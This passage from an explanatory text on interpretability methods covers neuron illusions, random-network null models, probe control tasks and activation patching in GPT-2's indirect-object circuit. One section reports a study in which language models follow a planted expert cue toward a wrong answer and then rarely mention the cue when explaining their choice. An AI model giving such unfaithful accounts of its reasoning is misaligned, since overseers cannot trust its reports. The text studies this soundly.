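Bausman (2022), in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, replies that asking about function first is fine if the researcher then asks what function cannot explain. Some ecologists instead start with models that treat all species as equivalent and let their numbers change through chance, migration and the appearance of new species. Stephen Hubbell compared such a model with five forest plots in Central America. The numbers of the most common trees were more similar across plots than the model allowed, so he concluded that competition between species mattered for those trees.

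Bausman also points out that no research method has a formal rule for when to give up on a kind of explanation. Lloyd admits that her own approach lacks one, and describes a case where stopping early would have been a mistake. Tree frogs and glass frogs are both green, apparently for camouflage. Biologists who asked why glass frogs produce the colour differently found that these frogs also reflect infrared light, as leaves do, and live alongside pit vipers, which hunt by sensing infrared. A researcher studying a single attention head can avoid much of this problem by testing a functional and a non-functional account on the same sentences from the start.

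### "Interpretability creationism"

Naomi Saphra (2023) makes a similar charge against research on neural networks in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She uses the title phrase for methods that analyse only the finished model and ignore how training produced it.

She begins by observing that people tell causal stories about traits even when they don't know the process that produced them, as in the folk tale of how the leopard got its spots. Researchers do the same when they find an attention pattern that follows grammar, or a neuron that responds to one kind of input, and infer that the model uses it. Finding the pattern doesn't show that the model uses it.

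Interventions help, but Saphra thinks they leave room for error. Changing a few units slightly may not reveal how they interact with other units. It can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training. If such a state can make a model behave erratically, she suggests, it could also produce patterns that look meaningful.

She then argues that training may leave behind structures the finished model does not need. Some may be vestiges, which have lost the function they once served, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects that never had a function. Early in training, language models behave much like simple counts of which words follow which, and only later show grammatical patterns, so a structure from the early period could outlast its use. Since nothing in a finished model marks a structure as a vestige, Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints.

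The argument depends mostly on the premise about vestiges, which the essay supports mainly with theories of how such structures could arise and with parallels from biology. That support is a reason to check for vestiges, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Her own work shows how a check can test rival explanations. She and her coauthors trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that they fell into clusters. They suspected that training runs had become trapped in different regions of the loss surface, which would explain why the models generalised differently. But the models in the worse cluster might have been slower, and would have joined the better cluster with more training. The team looked at several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, as the trapping explanation predicted. Some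 other models moved to the better cluster, so the rival explanation was right about those.

Saphra concedes that some claims can be established without studying a model's training history. People knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution, though she jokes that it was just as obvious to ancient people that "brains are refrigerators". Researchers can learn from a finished model that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She also says that causal claims require interventions, and watching a model train is not an intervention. So of the three claims about the attention head, only the origin claim has to be about training.

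### Four warning signs

The dispute in biology and Saphra's essay suggest four signs that a functional explanation cannot be refuted. For the claim that a head tracks the subject, they would look like this:

- No result is forbidden. The researcher says that the head "plays a role in syntax", and would accept attention to subjects, objects or verbs as support.
- The researcher considers no non-functional rival. The paper compares subject tracking with object tracking, but never asks whether the head simply favours early words.
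- The function changes after each failure. Subject tracking becomes noun tracking, then "tracking important words", and the researcher tests none of these on new sentences.
- Failures always count against the test. The sentences were unnatural, or the ablation was too crude, but the same sentences and the same ablation were fine when the result was positive.

A reader can look for the first two signs in a single paper, before anyone runs a test. The other two appear only over a series of results, and neither is conclusive, because Mayr was right that scientists often have to revise a hypothesis, and tests are sometimes faulty. A revision or a complaint about a test is a problem when nothing could show it to be wrong.

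### The many meanings of neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT places a marker at the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the marker's 768 final activations as a summary of the sentence. The team treated each of these activations as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from several collections through the model and, for a random selection of neurons, read the ten sentences from each collection that activated the neuron most.

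The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, although the model was the same. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates. In novels, they showed characters taking objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only the Quora questions could have reported that the neuron responds to song titles.

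To see how general this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. Some sets held the sentences that most activated a neuron, some held those that most activated a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, and some held sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

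| Source of the ten sentences | Sets read | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) |

A shared theme is about as common for a random direction as for a neuron. If random directions stand in for neurons with no special meaning, the likelihood ratio from finding a theme is 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, so the theme gives no reason to think the neuron is special. The themes also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

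Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences in each come from different regions. A simple classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be alike. The researchers tested this by measuring the overlap between the distances among the top sentences and the distances to their nearest neighbours. The overlap was higher where annotators had found a pattern (0.026 against 0.010), although the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the four collections individually. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

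They did find some evidence that directions in BERT have meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections. If the order were random, this would happen in about one in 13 million pairs. But the words that did this most often included "can", "is" and "that", which would give a less interesting label than "song titles".

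### Which rescues can fail?

Someone who still believes that neuron 221 is for song titles needs a rescue hypothesis, an extra assumption that explains why the other collections gave different results. All but one of the rescue hypotheses below can be tested.

| Rescue hypothesis | Test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The other collections contain too few questions about songs | Add such questions to them | Dates or pockets still come out on top |
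| A few unusual sentences produced the misleading themes | Remove the most unusual sentences | The themes still depend on the collection |
| The neuron has exactly three functions | Use a fifth collection | A fourth theme appears |
| The neuron really detects proper names | Replace the names with pronouns | Activation stays the same |
| The neuron detects a concept for which people have no word | None, as stated | Nothing |

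Bolukbasi and colleagues tested a version of the explanation that unusual sentences caused the illusion. This explanation was quite plausible, because the most distant 1% of sentences in the Quora collection accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of sentences.

The hypothesis about names fits all nine sentences that the paper quotes for neuron 221, which mention, for example, Eric Clapton, Everton and a character called Lara. But anyone could make up such a hypothesis after reading nine sentences. Many Wikipedia sentences contain names, so the hypothesis would also have to explain why these nine ranked above the others. It does rule out some results, though, so an afternoon's work could refute it.

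The hypothesis that neuron 221 has three functions is testable only if the list of functions is fixed. If a fifth collection reveals a fourth theme and the researcher just adds it to the list, the claim becomes "neuron 221 responds to whatever it responds to". The unnamed concept could also be real, but testing it requires predicting which new sentences will activate the neuron.

Rescuing an explanation from a failed prediction is legitimate if the rescue also predicts something else that researchers can check separately, even if it turns out to be false. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the motion of Mercury, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were legitimate because astronomers could use each one to work out where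 to look for the planet.

The same standard applies when researchers blame the test, for instance by saying that other components compensated for one they removed. A later dispute concerned methods that locate information by swapping part of a network's activations between inputs. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these methods can produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that the illusions seen in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. This reply also blames the test, but others can check it by changing the set-up and seeing whether the illusions disappear. Wu and colleagues also argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. If so, the definition is too broad to show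 that an explanation is wrong.

### Running the history again

Mayr wrote that biologists can reconstruct the history of a trait only by inference. They can rerun evolution in bacteria, but they can't rerun the evolution of zebras without biting flies. Researchers can run equivalent experiments on neural networks. They can train the same network from another seed, remove a kind of sentence from the data, or penalise a structure and see what the network learns without it.

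In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes an experiment in which researchers prevented an image classifier from developing highly selective neurons during training, such as ones that respond strongly only to cats. Its performance improved. This refutes the claim that a network needs selective neurons to perform well, which a researcher might infer from finding them in a trained network. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons, since the network trained without them is a different network. Watching an ordinary training run would not have refuted the claim, because the selective neurons would have appeared as usual.

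Training a model repeatedly with the same recipe but different random seeds also helps. Saphra argues that if a structure and a behaviour occur together across many seeds, with other differences controlled, they are probably linked. Researchers cannot get this evidence from a single finished model.

For the largest models, outside researchers often cannot do any of this. Saphra says that companies rarely share checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. A claim about how a behaviour arose in such a model usually has to rest on experiments with smaller networks and the assumption that the larger model developed in the same way.

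## Comparing a finding with networks that have learned nothing

A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training history can still make a copy of the model with random weights. Suppose an analysis of the trained model finds an attention head that seems to track subjects. If the same analysis finds a head in the random copy that seems to track them equally well, the first result is no evidence that the trained model learned to track subjects. The random copy is a null model, a comparison system built to lack the mechanism the researcher claims to have found.

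How much a passed test supports a claim depends on the ratio P(pass if true) / P(pass if false). Researchers would otherwise have to guess the denominator, but they can estimate it by running the analysis on many random networks as a null model. If 90 out of 100 random networks pass, the ratio cannot be higher than 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and, according to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where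 the signal appeared to follow the task.

A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If a voxel counts as active when chance alone would produce a signal at least that strong once in a thousand tests, noise will make about 130 voxels appear active. The usual remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.0000004. Researchers often ignored such corrections, so Bennett and colleagues wanted their field to apply them routinely.

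The scan of the dead salmon showed that the uncorrected analysis could find brain activity where there was none, but it didn't show that any particular finding in a living person was false, since a real effect would also have passed the uncorrected test.

### Saliency maps from random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two kinds of null model to obtain the saliency-map results described earlier. For the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. For the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a method gives the same map of a CT scan for a network trained on the real diagnoses and one trained on randomly assigned diagnoses,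 the map cannot explain what in the scan indicates the diagnosis.

Some methods passed, including the plain gradient map, which shows how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. This map was very different when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map at every stage.

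Methods that multiply the gradient by the input had mixed results. Their value for pixel i is roughly

Eᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so Eᵢ is zero there whatever the weights are. The digit's pixels mostly get nonzero values, with signs that depend on the weights. A random network's map therefore still has the shape of the digit, and people could easily mistake it for an explanation. But when Adebayo and colleagues compared the signed values, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

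The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome can also depend on how researchers randomise the weights. A failure therefore shows that a method was insensitive to the network with the images and randomisation used, but the method might pass with others.

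Passing both tests is weak evidence that a map is right. A program that used the network's weights to generate meaningless static would also pass, since different weights would give different static.

### Control tasks for probes

As in the Othello example, a probe can score well by learning the task itself. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations. Most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word from the activations could memorise that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

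Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a task that has nothing to do with grammar. They gave each word a random tag and kept it fixed, so that every "table" might get tag 17 and every "eat" tag 3, then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on parts of speech − accuracy on random tags

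Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. For part-of-speech tagging, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that it was unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

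The definition makes such comparisons hard to interpret. If two layers give nearly the same accuracy on parts of speech, any difference in selectivity must come almost entirely from accuracy on the random tags. The second layer was more selective mainly because the random tags assigned to words were harder to predict from it. That may be because the layer has replaced some information about individual words with information about grammar, but selectivity alone doesn't show this.

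*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too easy and too unlike language. A lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it by returning the tag each word had in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. If 5% of the words in the test are new and the guess is wrong for 80% of them, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 96%. Real parts of speech are harder to predict because some words, such as "run", have more than one.

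Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy on the task fell substantially for all three kinds of probe, so it must depend on the model's activations too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless states that high selectivity means the representation encodes the property. A safer conclusion is that the probe did not get its score merely by memorising words.

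### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find meaningful features without anyone having to choose a property first. An autoencoder takes a vector of activations x and turns it into a much longer vector z, almost all of whose entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z, called a latent, is meant to stand for one feature of the text. If x has 4,096 entries and z is 64 times as long, z has 262,144 latents, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model read the passages that most activate a latent and write an explanation of it. They score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to tell where the latent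 is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether such scores would be lower for networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied, on 100 million tokens of text. They compared five versions of each model:

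- The trained model.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A copy with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- A copy with the same replacement everywhere except in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back.
- A control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

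The explanations of 100 latents from each autoencoder were scored by marking some tokens in a text and having a language model judge which marks were right. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions did relatively worse.

One of the explanations shows how this can happen. In a copy with entirely random weights, one latent responded to the token "Stark" in Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark. The language model described the latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A paper could plausibly report a feature for authority on that basis.

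Heap and colleagues raise an objection to their own null model, which is that a random network still passes on structure from its input. Suppose an activation is a combination of a few sparse features z₀, so that x = Dz₀ plus some noise. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

Rx = (RD)z₀ + noise

The same few features are still present in the random network, but along different directions. An autoencoder could find them again, so the latent for "Stark" may correctly describe what the random network does. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether this or the survival of existing features matters more in the language models.

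This objection limits what the result refutes. The latent's activity does match the token "Stark", even in a random network. But a high score doesn't show that the network learned something, or that the feature arose because it lowered the loss, since these weights were never trained.

A different measure did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

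H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. H is 0 for a latent that responds only to "Stark", and 3 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, but in the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They object to treating a high average score as proof that the features are interesting.

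### A significance test against random networks

The 2026 revision of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these comparisons into a general test. It calls a result a "dead salmon" when a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. It also separates four ways in which interpretability findings go wrong:

- Estimation error. The result changes with the seed, the data or the settings, or appears only because nobody corrected for the number of comparisons.
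- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction and the network encodes the property in some more complicated way.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which the paper considers the deepest problem.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim. A researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations and reports that the network computes the concept.

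Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. The paper illustrates both with a BERT model whose weights are random. Some patterns in its activations correlated, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, with whether a film review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. A probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. The correction doesn't help with this result, because a random network may pass on enough information about words like "terrible" for the probe to predict sentiment.

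For the test, a researcher chooses a measure of success, such as the probe's accuracy, and applies the whole analysis to the trained network and to B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network, making B + 1 networks in total. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first among 21 networks would be 1/21.

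| Random networks that do at least as well | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/101 = 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 = 0.24 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 = 0.29 | 6/101 = 0.059 |

With 20 random networks, the trained network must beat all of them to pass at the 0.05 level. With 100, it can pass even if four of them match or beat it. But testing twelve layers separately with a Bonferroni correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12 for a layer to pass, which takes at least 239 random networks.

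The test can also account for the search that produced the finding. In the earlier example, a researcher compared 144 heads with 40 grammatical relations and reported the best match. For a fair comparison, the researcher can repeat the entire search in each random network and compare the trained network's best match with the best match from each of those searches. Testing only the head in the same position in each random network would be unfair, because nobody selected those heads for their scores.

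*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For the first two, it randomised all of BERT's weights. For the third, it kept the trained token embeddings of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and randomised only the layers above them.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with chance | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer is far better | No layer is distinguishable |
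| Parts of speech | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better, by much less than over chance |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | The embeddings alone are far better | The final layers are better |

At a threshold of 0.05, the sentiment result means that in every layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. This does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, each reduced to the average of its tokens' activations, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. A larger sample, or a task that depends on word order, such as distinguishing "not bad, just long" from "not long, just bad", might separate the trained network from the random ones.

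*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a careful claim about parts of speech. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing a trained network with a random one measures what the trained layers add, and a layer that adds nothing may still contain plenty of information about grammar.

For places, the measure was R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts. It was about 0.45 for the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly. By the end, their advantage over the random layers was about 25 standard deviations, but that figure is so large only because the random networks differed very little from one another. Since the embeddings came from training, this experiment is not evidence against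 the claim that training taught the model some geography. It shows that most of what a probe finds in the later layers was already in the embeddings.

Each null model answers a different question, so the choice has to fit the claim. *The Dead Salmons* lists several that researchers can build cheaply:

| Null model | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input alone produced the finding | Which of the many things the network learned is responsible |
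| Random layers on trained embeddings | The embeddings already contained everything found | Whether the later layers compute the property named or something related |
| Activations rotated at random | Any set of directions would have done as well as these neurons | Whether the network uses the neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The probe fitted noise | Whether the information was already in the input |
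| A partly trained checkpoint | The structure was complete by that point | Why it developed afterwards |

Rotating the activations cannot test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same answers. Rotation suits claims about single neurons, such as the claim that neuron 221 is for song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions as a similar null model.

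### Scrambling only the variable in the claim

Replacing a network's weights with random ones removes every effect of training. If a head attends to subjects more reliably than any head in a hundred random networks, training probably contributed, but the head may still be tracking the first noun rather than the subject.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a narrower comparison. The researcher keeps the trained network and the method of analysis, and scrambles only the variable named in the claim. The evidence is how far the real result exceeds the scrambled one.

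Eftekharizadeh's test case is a language model's account of its own answers. He gave models multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying an expert had concluded that a certain wrong option was right. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, two of them mentioned the expert in under 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. But an explanation that leaves out the cue might still depend on it, so he looked for the cue's influence inside the models.

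For each question, he recorded the model's activations with two cues that named different wrong options, and fitted directions that captured the difference. He then erased the part of the activation along the relevant direction and measured how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation moved towards their values under the other cue. A movement of 100% would equal the effect of changing the cue itself.

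In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95% of the variation in differences not used to fit them. Erasing them moved the probabilities by 0.28% (95% confidence interval 0.22% to 0.35%). This effect was tiny, but clearly larger than that of erasing random directions drawn to match the overall spread of the activations.

Then he scrambled the option labels in the data and fitted new directions by the same procedure. Erasing these directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, although they carried no information about which option the expert had named. He had decided beforehand that the claim would pass only if the upper confidence limit for this share was below 50%, so the claim failed. If he had used only the random directions, he would have had no reason to reject it.

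The scrambled null isn't perfect, since relabelling also changed which options were paired together. The size of the edits is less likely to explain the difference between the real and scrambled results. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, and the size of that part varies by direction, but here the real and scrambled edits were about the same size.

The same comparison can be made when researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved his measure by 0.194, but copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Someone who reported only the first number might have concluded that the explanation had picked up the cue, when changing the cue made almost no difference to the effect.

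One result did pass, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the part of the activation along the fitted direction with its value under the other cue moved the probabilities by 0.047%, and both null models did significantly worse. However, the real edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, and a bigger edit could produce a bigger effect whatever it represents. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass under the rule he had already set, but notes the difference in edit size as a reason to doubt it.

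Scrambling also cannot rule out an effect of something else that changes together with the variable. When the cue was switched but the answer was kept fixed, the original cue agreed with the answer and the new one contradicted it, so an effect could come from the disagreement rather than from the option the cue named. For the attention head, a researcher could assign the label "subject" to a random noun in each sentence. A head that follows the first noun would still match the real labels much better than the scrambled ones, because the subject usually comes first in ordinary English.

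### "Not established" and "false"

Eftekharizadeh accepts a claim that the explanation depends on the cue only if it beats its null model, the edits are comparable and the contrast isolates the right variable. If a claim fails, he calls it "not established" rather than false, because the cue might influence the explanation through another direction, a nonlinear code or components he did not test.

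A p-value of 0.3 in a comparison with random networks means that the trained network did not stand out from them on that measure. This could happen because it learned nothing relevant or because the test was too weak to detect what it learned.

The rule could make a functional explanation very hard to refute, since a researcher can always suggest another place to look. Eftekharizadeh limits this by allowing each method only one analysis of the test data. A researcher who replaces every method that fails will eventually find one that passes, and he does not count such a pass as evidence. His own data from Llama-3.2-1B show the danger. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.18% on the questions he used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero, but an effect of −0.06% on the test questions, with an interval that included zero.

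A negative result refutes more when the claim is specific. No number of failed tests can refute the claim that the explanation uses the cue somewhere in the network. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the confidence interval for the effect of erasing the fitted directions ended at 0.35% of the effect of changing the cue, so a claim that erasing them would produce at least 1% is almost certainly false.

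## Testing causal role by intervening on the trained network

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training contributed to a pattern, but the network may not use that pattern. To test a claim that it does, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

### A circuit for indirect objects

Much of the work on these tests concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that produce this prediction. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each.

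Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference between two tokens as the difference between their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. If one token's logit is higher by d, the model assigns it eᵈ times the probability of the other. The correct name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

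They traced this preference to a circuit of 26 heads, which does most of its work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

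The 26 heads also include two negative name movers, which lower the model's score for the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong.

### Removing a component

If a network needs a particular attention head for a task, ablating that head should make the network perform worse. If performance stays the same, the claim that the network needs the head is false, unless another component took over. The result also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the head's output.

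Suppose a head outputs 14 when the subject is plural and 6 when it is singular, and the two are equally common. Zero ablation replaces both values with 0. This removes the difference between singular and plural, but also the average of 10, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces both values with 10, which keeps the average, though later layers may never have received exactly 10 in training. Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen sentence. Later layers still receive 14 or 6, but the value no longer depends on the current subject.

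Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation. They computed the averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Averages from the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling activations. When researchers say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information the task needs, not that the network would work if the component always output zero. Resampling tests the intended claim more directly.

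### Patching in activations from another sentence

In activation patching, the researcher chooses which input the replacement comes from. The method uses a clean input, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted input that differs in some relevant way. The researcher copies a component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculates how much of the original behaviour returns:

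recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean sentence, −3.5 on the corrupted one and 2.1 after patching, then patching has recovered 5.6 of the 7-point gap, or 80%. A recovery near zero refutes the claim that restoring this component is enough to restore the behaviour. The researcher tests whether the behaviour depends on the component by patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

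Restoring a component in the corrupted run and corrupting it in the clean run can give different results, even when the network uses that component. If the behaviour requires two heads together, restoring only one does not recover it. If either head is enough, corrupting only one does not disrupt it. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss a component that the network uses.

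Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching to find which heads affected the output directly. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, and held all the other heads at their original values so that none could pass the change on or compensate for it. Three heads in the last layers pushed the output strongly towards the right name.

This showed that the heads mattered, but not that they copied names. To test whether they did, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write to the output if it attended only to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Heads that supported the right name in some other way would probably have failed this test.

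### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests an explicit algorithm as an explanation of the network. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable, such as the position of the repeated name, and specifies which activations hold that variable. The researcher then takes a pair of inputs and works out what the algorithm would answer on the first if the variable had its value from the second. Next, the researcher runs the network on the first input, with those activations copied from its run on the second. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

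*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the general theory behind such comparisons, in which a readable algorithm can count as a faithful simplification of a network.

Wang and colleagues ran closely related experiments to test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position, although they reported average logit differences instead of an accuracy score. Suppose the original sentence begins "When Mary and John", and the heads' outputs come from a sentence that begins "When John and Mary". John gives the drink in both, so the repeated name is the same, but its first occurrence is in a different place. If the heads pass on only the name, the model should still answer "Mary". If they pass on only the position, it should avoid the first name in the original sentence, "Mary", and answer "John".

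| Information about the name | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Opposite name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The table gives the average logit difference, which is negative if the wrong name had the higher logit on average. Reversing only the position made the difference negative, which refutes the claim that the heads pass on only the name. Reversing only the name halved the difference, so the heads don't pass on only the position either.

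A low accuracy score refutes the combined claim that the network implements the algorithm and stores the algorithm's variable in the tested location. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong correspondence may miss causal structure that the network has.

A high score may also depend on how many unit values the researcher swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports an experiment that simplified a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a layer. The simplified and original networks agreed in 99% of trials when each of these units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

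### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once by making all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is true. In an example from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers, and C plays no part. The procedure starts from the output and works backwards:

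1. Choose an input, say (5, 6, 7).
2. For each component that the hypothesis calls relevant, choose another input on which it should give the same answer. A's input could be (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Repeat this for the components that feed into it, choosing new inputs each time.
4. Give every component or number that the hypothesis calls irrelevant a value from a random input.
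5. Run the network with all these replacements and compare its loss with the original loss.

If the explanation is right, the loss should barely change. Redwood Research converts the change into a percentage, where 100% means the original loss and 0% means the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled among the inputs.

They tried this on a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to their explanation, two heads check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match and that the sequence starts with an opening bracket. Another head checks that no bracket closes before its partner opens. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when they added details about how the two heads get their information, 84% when they instead added details about the other head, and 72% when they added both. A more specific explanation allows more replacements,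 so the test can reveal more errors.

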